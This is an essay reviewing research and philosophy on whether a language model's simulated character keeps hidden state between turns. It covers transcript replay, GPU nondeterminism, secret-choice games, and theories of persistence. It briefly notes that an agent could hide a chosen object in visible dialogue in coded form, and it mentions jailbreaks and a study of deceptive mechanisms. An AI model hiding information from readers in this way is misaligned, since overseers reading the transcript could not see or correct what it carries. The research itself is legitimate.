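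Other files are meant to produce a particular manner. *RWKV World 7B 2.1 State PengBo Style* is apparently named after Bo Peng, who created RWKV. *Can RWKV state encode abstract behavioral dispositions?*, a post by the developer of an agent called Cophy, proposes using the state as a lasting basis for an agent's identity. The developer reports that tuning reliably carried over style and tone but could not add specific facts, and wanted to test whether it could also instil dispositions such as admitting uncertainty or treating safety rules as hard limits. The post has no results for those tests and no data to support the claim about facts.

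The trouble with facts is unlikely to come from a lack of room in the state. Subramani and colleagues took LSTM language models trained on news, froze the weights and searched for a vector that would make the model produce one chosen sentence. With a vector of 4,096 numbers, their largest model correctly reproduced about 99 per cent of the tokens in 100 test sentences. Longer sentences were harder. The vector served as the starting state, and the program also added it to the state at every step because its content would otherwise fade. The result shows that numbers from outside the transcript can determine an exact sentence, but it is weaker evidence about what a starting state can do alone.

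The two findings are compatible. Subramani and colleagues fitted one vector to one sentence, while state tuning fits one state to a whole set of examples. Those examples share mostly their style, so the tuned state probably encodes that style.

Xiao generates starting states from descriptions with a diffusion model instead of training them. Diffusion models turn random noise into a finished result in many small steps. Xiao trained this one on pairs of texts and the states they produced in an RWKV model with 0.1 billion weights. In one example, Xiao blended a state for a story about perseverance with another for a desert facing climate change, and the RWKV model wrote a story that combined them. The evidence for the stories' quality is a few selected outputs.

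Xiao also ran the model on prompts such as "Act as a Nutritionist" and found that the resulting states formed groups, with technical roles separate from storytellers and poets. This suggests a state can reflect the kind of character the model is playing. But prompts for technical roles share a lot of vocabulary, so the groups may reflect the topic as much as the persona. Replaying the text would recover all of these states, because they were computed from it.

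Loading a tuned or generated state only changes the initial state s_0, which is otherwise zero. An investigator who has the state file can replay the conversation as usual, but with only the transcript they will compute the wrong state, with no sign of the error in the text.

### Changed weights and random numbers

Replay can still work when a model's weights change during use. In test-time training, the text determines each change, so a replay can reproduce the changes by starting from the same weights and taking the same steps at the same points. For the sleep method of Lee and colleagues, the replay must also repeat the extra passes and clear the cache when the original run did. Replay from one transcript would fail if the changes persisted after the conversation ended. Mara's starting weights would then depend on earlier conversations, perhaps with other users, and the investigator would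 need those transcripts too. Replay also fails if the provider replaces the model without keeping the old weights.

Random numbers are a problem for recomputing the state only when they affect it other than through the sampled tokens. This happens in looped transformers, where the random values that start the working state affect what the model writes into the cache, so a replay gives a somewhat different cache unless the program records those values. Xiao's generated states depend on the diffusion model's starting noise, and by arranging that noise Xiao could make the later text more repetitive or more chaotic. Computers usually derive random numbers from a single number, the seed, so saving the seed is normally enough to repeat them.

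Unrecorded noise makes the state unpredictable but carries no information about the conversation. If a program added such noise to Mara's state, it might change her answer, and no one could work out why from the transcript.

### Rounding

Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of users' requests it is processing together.

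Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows the effect. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next token instead of sampling. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, the answers split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the routines for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation with versions that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

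Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. They attribute the variation to the order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and rejects it, because repeating the same multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same bits. It attributes the variation that ordinary users see to changes in server load, which change the batch size.

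These figures overstate the problem for replay. In both studies, each run chose its own tokens, so one different choice could change everything after it. A replay uses the recorded tokens, so it can't diverge from the original run in this way.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how closely a recomputation matches the original output. A program that samples often adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. A checker who has the seed can recompute the scores and add the same random numbers. More than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. A second method compares short fingerprints of the network's internal vectors with fingerprints from a replay. Two output tokens were enough to detect that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, so ordinary rounding differences must be much smaller than those from compression. A match shows only that the vectors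 come from running the model on that text. If a person wrote Mara's lines by hand and ran the model over them, the fingerprints would also match.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, may add a larger difference. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of sub-network can depend on the other sequences in the batch when capacity is limited. Another user's text could then affect Mara's state without appearing in her transcript. The Qwen3 model in the Feynman test is a mixture-of-experts model and still gave identical answers with the new routines, but every request in that test had the same prompt.

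None of these studies measured a recurrent state. In a linear layer with decay factor a, a rounding error of at most e per token adds up to no more than about e / (1 − a), which is 10e when a is 0.9 and 1,000e when a is 0.999. The error could therefore grow much larger in a slow-fading entry than in a fast-fading one, but it would stay within this bound. Replaying the transcript in parallel also groups the multiplications differently from the original token-by-token run, which is another source of small differences.

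Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable slows the model down. In a test of 1,000 requests, Thinking Machines Lab's best deterministic version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

The table sets out what a replay recovers in each case. Except in the second row, the results hold only up to rounding.

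| Design and deployment | What replay needs besides the visible text and the weights | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, nothing deleted | Nothing | The whole KV cache |
| The same, with batch-invariant routines on the same hardware and software | Nothing | The whole KV cache, bit for bit |
| Recurrent, state-space or hybrid model started from zeros | Nothing | The recurrent state and any cache |
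| Transformer with latent feedback | Nothing, but it must run token by token | The cache and the last vector |
| Test-time training within one conversation | The schedule of updates | The changed weights |
| Transformer with text deleted and later rows kept | The deleted text and the points of deletion | The cache; from the visible text alone, a different cache |
| Recurrent model with a tuned or generated starting state | The state file | The state; without the file, wrong values that last longest in slow-fading entries |
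| Recurrent model started from another conversation | That conversation's text, or a copy of its final state | As for a tuned state |
| Looped transformer with random starting values | The random numbers or their seed | The cache; without them, an approximation |
| Mixture-of-experts model whose routing depends on the batch | The other requests in the batch | The cache; without them, an approximation |

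## Does a simulated character keep a secret choice between turns?

Suppose a user asks Mara, a simulated character, to hide a key in one of ten numbered drawers without saying which, and she answers "Done." Replaying the transcript can recompute the network's state at that point, but that state may not encode a choice of drawer. If it does, a fact about Mara that no reader of the conversation could see has lasted from one turn to the next.

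Shanahan and colleagues argued that a simulated character does not keep a secret choice between turns. In their example, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to identify it in twenty yes/no questions. A person would settle on one object, but the chatbot generates each answer to fit the ones already given, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. Some chat programs let the user test this by regenerating a reply. If the user gives up and the chatbot says the object was a teapot, regenerating that reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. This couldn't happen if the chatbot had settled on the teapot at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to a "surprise" version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody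 picks an object in advance and the questions determine what it is.

### Ten answers that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 for latent state persistence, their term for the ability to hold and use a value over several turns without writing it down. This is a different team from the one that built the Latent Recurrent Transformer.

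In their number game, the user asks the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10. A fixed reply confirms that it has done so, and the user then asks whether the number is i. The researchers ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten values of i. If the model already has a number x when the question arrives, and answers honestly, it says yes only when x = i. The rates of "yes" must then satisfy

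P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1

Eleven of the 17 models scored below 0.05, meaning they answered "no" to almost every possible number after replying that they had one. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.98, LLaMA-3.1-405B 1.195, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 0.64. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o scored 1.085, while the May and November 2024 releases scored 0. Most of the "yes" answers were for the number 7, which people also tend to pick when asked for a number.

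A score of 1 doesn't show that a model had a number in mind. A program that said "yes" at random one time in ten would also score 1 on average. GPT-4o's score looks like this kind of coincidence, because the score changed erratically when Huang and colleagues changed the range.

| Numbers to choose from | Total for GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.18 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.6 |
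| 1 to 7 | 0.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 2.025 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.085 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 to 30 | 0 |
| 1 to 40 | 0.005 |

A stored number would have to meet a stricter requirement than the sum. The instruction and the confirmation were the same in every trial, so the network was in the same state, apart from rounding, whenever a question arrived. If that state had held a number, it would have been the same number every time, and GPT-4o would have said yes in every trial for that number and in none for the other nine. Instead, it said yes in 60.5 per cent of the trials for 7, 20 per cent of those for 6 and 12.5 per cent of those for 8. Two hundred people who had each picked a number might produce such a spread, but a single network in the same state each time can produce it only through the random draw of the answer.

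### Sixty objects and a number trick

In the yes-no game, the model thinks of an object, and the user asks up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The researchers had ranked 60 objects by volume, length, weight, density and hardness. A trial ended when no object on the list fitted all the answers. A player with an object in mind only has to compare it with each new one, but a model without one has to keep each answer consistent with all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

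GPT-4o-mini lasted 41.43 questions on average and contradicted itself in all 200 trials. GPT-4o lasted 74.55 and reached the end in 13.5 per cent of trials. The researchers then gave GPT-4o two kinds of help.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Average questions before a contradiction | Trials without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| The correct rankings | 55.34 | 3.0% |
| The chosen object, named at every step | 68.33 | 21.0% |
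| Both | 87.81 | 27.5% |

A model with both the object and the rankings in its prompt has no hidden choice to keep, but it failed 72.5 per cent of the time. Ordinary slips could explain most of those failures, since a model that gave a fatal wrong answer to one question in 200 would fail about 71 per cent of 250-question trials. Huang and colleagues take the last row as confirmation that keeping a hidden choice is the main obstacle. The missing choice probably matters, but we can't tell from this game whether it matters most.

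The third experiment uses a magician's routine. Suppose a spectator thinks of the numbers 3, 8, 5 and 1, and repeats them to make 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1. Moving the first number to the end gives 8 5 1 3 8 5 1 3. The spectator then takes the first three numbers and inserts them somewhere in the middle, for example to make 3 8 8 5 1 5 1 3. The first and last numbers now match, whatever the original four were. The spectator sets the first one aside, and the remaining steps rearrange and remove numbers until only the last one is left, which always equals the one set aside.

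The model plays the spectator without writing anything down, then must give both numbers at the end. Over 150 trials, GPT-4o's releases gave matching numbers at most 2.7 per cent of the time. The best model without written reasoning, LLaMA-3.1-405B, did so 26 per cent of the time. Step-by-step prompting raised DeepSeek-V3's rate from 2.7 to 32 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was right every time, and OpenAI's o3-mini was right 96.7 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues see written reasoning as a way around the missing memory. The earlier turns were scripted, so a reasoning model could choose four numbers at the last question and work through the whole trick in writing.

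A model can also pass by giving a number it often produces both times. The model o4-mini succeeded in 36 per cent of trials, and the number 7 appeared in 68.5 per cent of its correct answers.

### Newer models and private notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use a better test, because it compares several answers from the same conversation. In a game of Hangman, the model picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, a program copies the conversation into branches. In one branch it asks the model to reveal the word, and in each of the others it asks whether the secret is a particular word that fits the letters so far. The model passes if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects the others. In a second game, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness.

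They ran each game 50 times with four models, two versions of GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion weights) and two of Qwen3 (32 and 235 billion). The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four.

| What the model had besides the public conversation | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four systems that retrieve notes on the conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
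| All its private reasoning from earlier turns | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The lowest figures for the hidden illness in the last two rows come from the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which tended to reveal the illness. Without private text, the smaller GPT-OSS model usually denied every candidate, while the larger one often confirmed several Hangman words. The private notes were usually under 100 tokens long and gave the secret in plain words, for example "planet". The player can't see these notes, but anyone with access to the full transcript can read them.

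On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three started a game and, when challenged, replied that they had no stored word. Gemini's reasoning summary gave the secret word as "GALAXY" at the first turn. When the player guessed the letter A, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. This was one conversation per product, so it doesn't show how often such switches happen.

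Mozer and colleagues report similar behaviour when Gemini 3 plays a number game. In fast mode, it answered that its number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. In thinking mode, it chose 42 in its reasoning, correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60, and then answered "lower" to a guess of 42. Mozer and colleagues say the 42 was still in the model's input, which would mean the model failed to use it. But according to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard private reasoning between turns. If Gemini's did so here, the 42 was no longer available.

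### Is the architecture to blame?

Huang and colleagues conclude that transformers have a fundamental architectural gap and suggest that state-space models or recurrent networks might do better. Mozer and colleagues also call for recurrence, because tracking a state that keeps changing can take more layers than a transformer has. A secret drawer doesn't change, so a transformer could store it by choosing once and looking the choice up later, which attention does well. The choice takes about 3.3 bits, a tiny fraction of what the cache entries for the word "Done" can hold. Kontonis and colleagues recovered planted codes from summaries, which showed that cache entries can hold details missing from their own text.

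A deterministic network, recurrent or otherwise, cannot hold different secret choices in two conversations with identical text. Shkolnikov (2026) builds an experiment on this point in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and had the program insert the reply "DONE". Every run therefore reached the same state, so no run could hold a choice of its own. When he later asked for the choice, the models spread their answers over the ten options. But they kept a choice reliably once the text contained one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they put about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability on it. When he let them pick an option by sampling and put the result into the conversation, their later answers followed it in about 99 per cent of branches.

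Baldelli and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to go further. They claim that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't both leave its secret undetermined by that conversation and answer consistently with one fixed secret. Their proof considers a moment when two words still fit. For example, the player might have found the E and the T at the end of a six-letter word, which could be "planet" or "basket", and then guess P. The agent's reply depends only on the conversation, so it can't be right for both words.

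But the agent only has to be right for its own word. A host who always chose "planet" would answer every guess correctly, and "basket" would remain possible until the P. This host meets both conditions as the paper defines them. The argument proves only that an agent of this kind can't have different secrets after identical conversations. A host who always picks "planet" isn't far-fetched, since the larger GPT-OSS model named "planet" more often than any other word when asked to reveal its secret. Even so, the model passed the Hangman test only 12 per cent of the time without private text, so having a favourite word at the end didn't make it answer the earlier guesses by that word.

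A character's secret choice can vary between conversations if the text varies. For Mara to pick evenly among ten drawers, the earlier text must supply about 3.3 bits of variation. Her reply supplies none if it has to be exactly "Done." If the model can word the reply freely, the drawer could depend on whether she says "Done." or "All right, it's hidden." Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent could also record its chosen object in the visible dialogue in coded form. In either case a reader might notice nothing unusual, but someone replaying the text could recover the choice.

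Training offers a simpler explanation than architecture for why models don't keep a secret choice. A network trained to predict text has a higher loss if it commits to a choice too early. If stories reveal each of ten drawers equally often, a network that gives every drawer a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 3.3 bits at each reveal. A network that settles on one drawer beforehand, giving it 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, has an average loss of 6.0 bits. The same penalty applies to a recurrent network trained on the same text.

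There is some evidence that training can make a model change its secret choice less often. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of ten numbers and answer questions about it. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate branch which number it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns. The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a transformer, with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it gave at the first check. Its answer changed on 14.0 per cent of turns after training, down from 36.8 per cent, with no change to the architecture.

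Shkolnikov objects that the checking question adds text and so creates a new state, which the answer may reflect instead of an earlier choice. In his experiment, the same sort of drift almost disappeared when the prompt contained a choice. The training result has a similar weakness, because the model may have learned to give the same favourite whenever asked. About 95 per cent of its conversations still included at least one change.

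Networks can choose an answer before they write it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds that Qwen3 models' preference between "yes" and "no" became stable before the answer appeared in the text, in every main condition. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies questions for which two documents support different answers. A simple measurement on a Qwen model's internal vectors predicted almost perfectly which document it would follow. The signal was clear only around the time of the answer, and much weaker at the end of the prompt and the start of the response. These are choices within one reply, and they suggest that the network makes a choice when the answer requires one, which in Mara's case would be when the user asks for the drawer.

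### Swapping states between conversations

No published test of this kind seems designed to compare recurrent or hybrid models with transformers, and Huang and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Qwen 3.6 may be a hybrid, since Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are, but Shkolnikov's experiment doesn't separate the effect of recurrent layers from that of attention. But his software saves a model's state and restores it for each question, which is most of what a proper test needs.

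An experimenter could run a hybrid model on many versions of Mara's conversation that differ only in some small talk at the start. Each ends with the request to hide the key and the reply "Done." The program saves the model's state at that point and starts eleven branches from it. One asks where the key is, and each of the other ten asks whether it is in a particular drawer. The experimenter reads the probabilities of the answers directly, so random sampling doesn't affect the result. A conversation counts as containing a choice only if the model strongly favours "yes" for exactly one drawer and names the same drawer when asked where the key is.

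The experimenter then picks two such conversations, A with drawer 3 and B with drawer 8. The program copies A's recurrent state into B, leaves B's KV cache in place, and reruns the questions.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No conversation contains a choice in the first place | The model makes up a drawer when asked, and there is nothing to swap |
| B's answer changes to drawer 3 | The recurrent layers carry the choice, and the model uses it |
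| B's answer stays at drawer 8 | The cache carries the choice, or the network works it out again from cached text |
| B gives no consistent answer | The choice depends on both parts, or mixing the states has damaged the model |

Two controls would help to interpret these results. The first would swap states between conversations that have the same drawer. This should change nothing, so any change would mean that the procedure itself is causing damage. The second would swap states between conversations whose text names the drawers, to check whether the recurrent state can carry a drawer that the model has certainly read.

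The method has to change for other designs. A purely recurrent network carries the past only in its state, so replacing the whole state would just continue conversation A. The experimenter would have to swap a few layers at a time to find where the choice was stored. In a transformer, the program could copy only the cache entries for "Done." If B's answer then changed to drawer 3, the choice of drawer had already been made by that point in A.

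Whatever the result of the swap, the experimenter should also replay A's transcript from the usual starting state. If the model favours drawer 3 again, the text and the weights were enough to determine the secret. If it reliably favours a different drawer, something outside the transcript, such as a tuned starting state, influenced the original choice.

Current models would probably fail at the first step, whatever their architecture, because their training does little to reward choosing a drawer early. It would be fairer to train a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid of equal size on games that reward a consistent hidden choice, and then run the swap on each. If all three learned to keep a choice, that would suggest the failures so far came from training. If only the networks with a recurrent state learned it, that would support the architectural explanation.

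## Would a carried state make a character continuous in a way that text does not?

If copying a hybrid model's recurrent state from one conversation into another made Mara name a different drawer, this swap test would let experimenters identify which part of the model held the choice. They still couldn't say whether Mara had persisted from one turn to the next, because philosophers disagree about what has to persist. Some locate a character in the conversation, and others in the computation that a KV cache links from token to token. Research on how models track changing situations suggests a stricter standard, which would require a compact state that the network updates with every event.

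### A character made of conversation

Jonathan Birch, who calls the lasting companion an illusion, judges persistence by psychological continuity. Philosophers who follow Derek Parfit define this as a chain of causal links between mental states, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention. These links don't require recall. Keeling and Street note that a forgotten childhood fear of heights may still make an adult avoid ledges. Birch allows that a single forward pass might have momentary mental states, but he finds no suitable links between passes. He compares successive passes to one doctor taking over from another with the clinical notes.

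Keeling and Street reply that two copies of one model are more like a doctor and an exact duplicate with the same memories and habits, a case where it is much less obvious that continuity breaks. Their main argument relies on Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it gives a shorter description of something than a complete list of its parts would. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a "glider" is a real pattern because an observer can predict where it will go without checking every cell. A user can likewise predict a chatbot's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, though predicting it from the hardware would be infeasible. For example, a user who scolds the character for being condescending can expect it to apologise profusely the next time.

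Keeling and Street compare a character that several machines produce in turn to the magician in the film *The Prestige*, who is really a pair of twins. But if a user "jailbreaks" the model, using a prompt to get it to drop its usual restraints, Keeling and Street think the sudden change of behaviour may mean that a new character has replaced the old one.

Chalmers, who speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, also ties the character to the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a post about the debate, reports that he compares the character to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Customers deal with one persistent virtual object, even though computers around the world may run it. The comparison answers Birch's point about scattered hardware, but it does less to show psychological continuity, because a cart is little more than a record of its contents, and Birch already accepts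 that the record of a conversation persists.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) accepts more than one referent for a chatbot's "I" and doesn't look for a single correct one. If a chatbot denies having claimed to feel happiness, and the user is thinking of a different conversation, "I" must refer to something confined to the current one. If it says that it is still learning and that the exchange will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond that conversation. Shanahan describes the self of a single conversation as one that flickers into being with each exchange and lies dormant in between. A program can pause indefinitely between two tokens without changing the output.

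Shanahan describes this conversation-bound self both as the model plus the suspended computational state of the conversation and as the transcript plus the program. For an ordinary transformer these descriptions are equivalent, because replaying the transcript reconstructs the state. They differ when a program deletes text and keeps the state.

### Links in the cache

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how much passes between tokens. They count 64,000 links to earlier positions when Meta's Llama 3 70B makes its prediction at token 101, since 8 heads in each of 80 layers read 100 positions. Each link carries 128 numbers. They call these links attention streams and note that janus wrote similarly about "KV streams" in 2025.

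Information can also travel through these links in several steps, because a token reads vectors that already contain what earlier tokens had read. If a detail starts at "lighthouse" and has ten layers to reach a token ten places later, each layer can move it forward by any number of places or leave it where it is, which gives 92,378 possible routes. The later token receives a blend of the detail as processed along many of these routes.

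These counts measure the size of the computation, not how much information it contains beyond the text. A hundred tokens take at most about 1,700 bits to record, and those bits, together with the weights, determine the signal on all 64,000 links.

A better argument is that the links can carry information that the text does not. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which Claude was asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The internal signal for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and attention then carried it forward and steered the words towards the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin consider this signal similar to an intention, because it forms before the action, helps to produce it and represents its outcome. A reader who saw only the words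 "His hunger" could not have known about the plan.

But the plan lasted for one line of verse, while Mara's grudge would have to last for many turns. The experiments on secret choices give little reason to expect a model to keep a plan that long unless it is written in the text. Replaying the text would also recover the rabbit plan.

When a conversation switches to a new model, that model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it has to read the transcript and compute its own. If the switch happened after "His hunger", the new model might plan a different ending, such as "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then hosts two successive minds. Even if he agreed with them on every fact about the computation, Chalmers would accept one character, because his *thread* joins successive models when each takes over the conversation from the last. Keeling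 and Street could do the same.

### A compact state that changes

Mozer and colleagues base their case for recurrence on a state that the network updates with each new input. They use the term *belief state* for a compact summary of what an agent knows about its surroundings. The summary must be sufficient, meaning that no other information about the past would improve the agent's predictions. It can be a set of facts or a probability distribution over possible situations. Mozer and colleagues don't discuss whether characters persist.

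Applied to characters, this standard would favour recurrent networks, because only a running summary of Mara would count as her persisting, while a KV cache would store the materials for her. But it is hard to see why compactness should matter for identity, since a person with a perfect memory for conversations would be no less continuous than a forgetful one. Updating matters more because it lets an insult change the state that produces every later reply. A transformer can get a similar effect if each new token attends to the insult in the cache.

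### The belief-state account

The idea of a belief state also describes more exactly what a simulated character is. A program that predicts text has only the words, but the writer's condition also affected what came next. To predict well, the program has to estimate how likely each possible condition is.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), by Shai and colleagues, illustrates this with a hidden process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit, producing sequences such as 010011010. The predictor sees the digits but isn't told where in the cycle the text began. The table is calculated using Bayes' rule, with all three starting points equally likely.

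| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three middle columns are the belief state, which contains more than the chances for the next digit. After 0, 1 and after 1, 0, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after that must be 0 in one case and 1 in the other. A predictor that remembered only the next-digit chances could not tell the two cases apart.

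Shai and colleagues found that a transformer represents these belief states in its residual stream, the vector that each layer updates in turn. They emphasise that the network has to keep track of where in the hidden process the text is, as well as learn how the process works. The network had no recurrent state, so a belief state can exist at every token even if no single summary passes from one token to the next. The researchers knew the hidden process in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the hidden conditions a speaker might be in during ordinary conversation.

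Applied to Mara, the account treats the superposition that Shanahan and colleagues described as a probability distribution. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to just two kinds of keeper, a careful one who would have lit the lamp 90 per cent of the time and a careless one who would have lit it 30 per cent of the time. When the answer is "Yes", the probability of the careful keeper rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. Each later line changes the probabilities again. The character at any moment is the whole distribution, which in a real model would cover many more kinds of keeper.

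A belief state describes the predictor's uncertainty about a speaker. A person who wrote the text had a condition of their own, which the predictor could get wrong, but when the model writes Mara's lines there is no such person. Sampling determines her condition one word at a time, as it did with the lamp. The belief state is therefore the best candidate for something of Mara's that persists, but it is a set of expectations about her, not a mind with the contents it predicts.

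Recent work on personas suggests that part of this distribution could be stored in little space. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models answer questions in 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost", and averaged the internal vectors for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, 4 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles close to the usual helpful assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons. A model might therefore record Mara's broad type in a handful of numbers, but it would need many more to record what makes her this particular keeper, such as the dead brother and the lit lamp.

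Knowing about a character is also different from speaking as that character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* calls these represented and enacted identity. Some agents that had lost their standing instructions still replied appropriately but identified themselves as the software that ran them. Further conversation seemed to bring the persona back, but only 1 of 18 agents still spoke as the persona afterwards, even though the history still described it. All 17 agents that had kept their instructions did. In terms of belief states, a model can be nearly certain of what Mara is like and still give a low probability to her being the next speaker.

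Training could make transformers better at forming compact states. Mozer and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 on extra training losses that push models to combine many updates in one step where such a shortcut exists. A model trained this way might form a clearer summary of Mara, but it would still compute that summary from the cache.

### A recurrent state for an author

Researchers have already built a recurrent state to represent the person behind a text. In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) objected that ordinary language models treat documents by the same person as unrelated. They wanted a model to predict someone's next post from a state based on that person's earlier posts, and to update the state as the person's moods and circumstances changed.

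Their model, HaRT, adds such a state to GPT-2. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at a time, while the researchers estimated that an average Twitter user's history runs to more than 12,000. HaRT puts an author's posts in order of time, cuts them into blocks and updates one vector after each block:

U_i = tanh(W_U U_{i−1} + W_H H_i)

Here U_i is the author's state after block i, H_i is the output of the network's eleventh layer for that block, and W_U and W_H are trained matrices. For the next block, the second layer combines the state with its input to compute queries, but leaves keys and values unchanged. The state can therefore change which words in the current block the layer attends to, but it can't directly supply a fact from an earlier post. If HaRT processed Mara's posts, her brother's death might affect how it processed a later post about the sea, but the layer would have no stored row about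 the death to look up.

The researchers trained the model on Facebook posts and tweets from 96,000 people, using at most eight blocks per person. They then adapted it to judge the stance and sentiment of single messages, and to estimate the writers' ages and one personality trait, openness. They reported matching or beating the best results at the time on all four tasks. For text prediction, they compared it with a GPT-2 model trained on single messages, so that comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the recurrent state or from seeing more of each person's writing.

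HaRT shows that one vector can hold something useful about an author across many documents, but this is only weak evidence that a character persists in the vector. The posts came from real people with lives outside the text, and the vector summarised evidence about them, as a belief state does. Every author also began with the same vector, an average drawn from the posts of more than 500 people, so the vector initially represented a typical author and was then updated as HaRT processed each author's posts.

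### Four cases

The views lead to different conclusions when text and state don't match. Keeling and Street hold the conversation view, as does Chalmers, while Beckmann and Butlin hold the cache view. The compact-state view extends an argument by Mozer and colleagues to characters.

| Case | Conversation view | Cache view | Compact-state view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program deletes the state and rebuilds it by replay | Same character | Same instance after an interruption, or a new one that repeats the old one's history | Same character if the rebuilt state matches |
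| The program deletes text and keeps the state | Unclear, because the record no longer explains the behaviour | Same instance, still under the influence of the deleted text | Same character |
| The program puts one conversation's state under another's text | A new character appears under the old text | The character follows the cache | The character follows the state |
| Two different pasts end in the same state | Two histories with one future | Two instances | No difference from that point on |

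Moving a cache between machines takes a lot of resources, so according to Beckmann and Butlin the usual practice is to delete the state and rebuild it from the transcript. They leave open whether the same instance continues. The argument that it does is that the earlier states produced the transcript, which causally links them to the later states rebuilt from it.

That reason fails if somebody else wrote the transcript. Suppose a novelist types all of Mara's lines and the model then takes over. Once the model has read those lines, its cache is the same as if it had written them itself. On the causal reading, Mara begins only when the model takes over, but a user who knew only the transcript and the cache would think she had been there all along. Beckmann and Butlin's second reading therefore depends on a fact about the past that isn't recorded in the state. The novelist matters less for Keeling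 and Street, because they take the character's psychology to depend on the conversation and on how the model would continue it.

Suppose the program deletes the insult about Mara's brother from the transcript but keeps the state, and Mara is still curt 2,000 tokens later. Keeling and Street's view gives conflicting answers about whether she still holds a grudge. They say that the conversation and the model's dispositions fully constitute a character's psychology, and a new reader would find no grudge in the conversation that remains. But they also say that a character has whatever mental states best predict its behaviour, and the best prediction of Mara's next reply includes a grudge. They could respond that the insult is still part of the conversation even though the program no longer stores it. The character would then depend on something that may be missing from both the current transcript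 and the user's screen.

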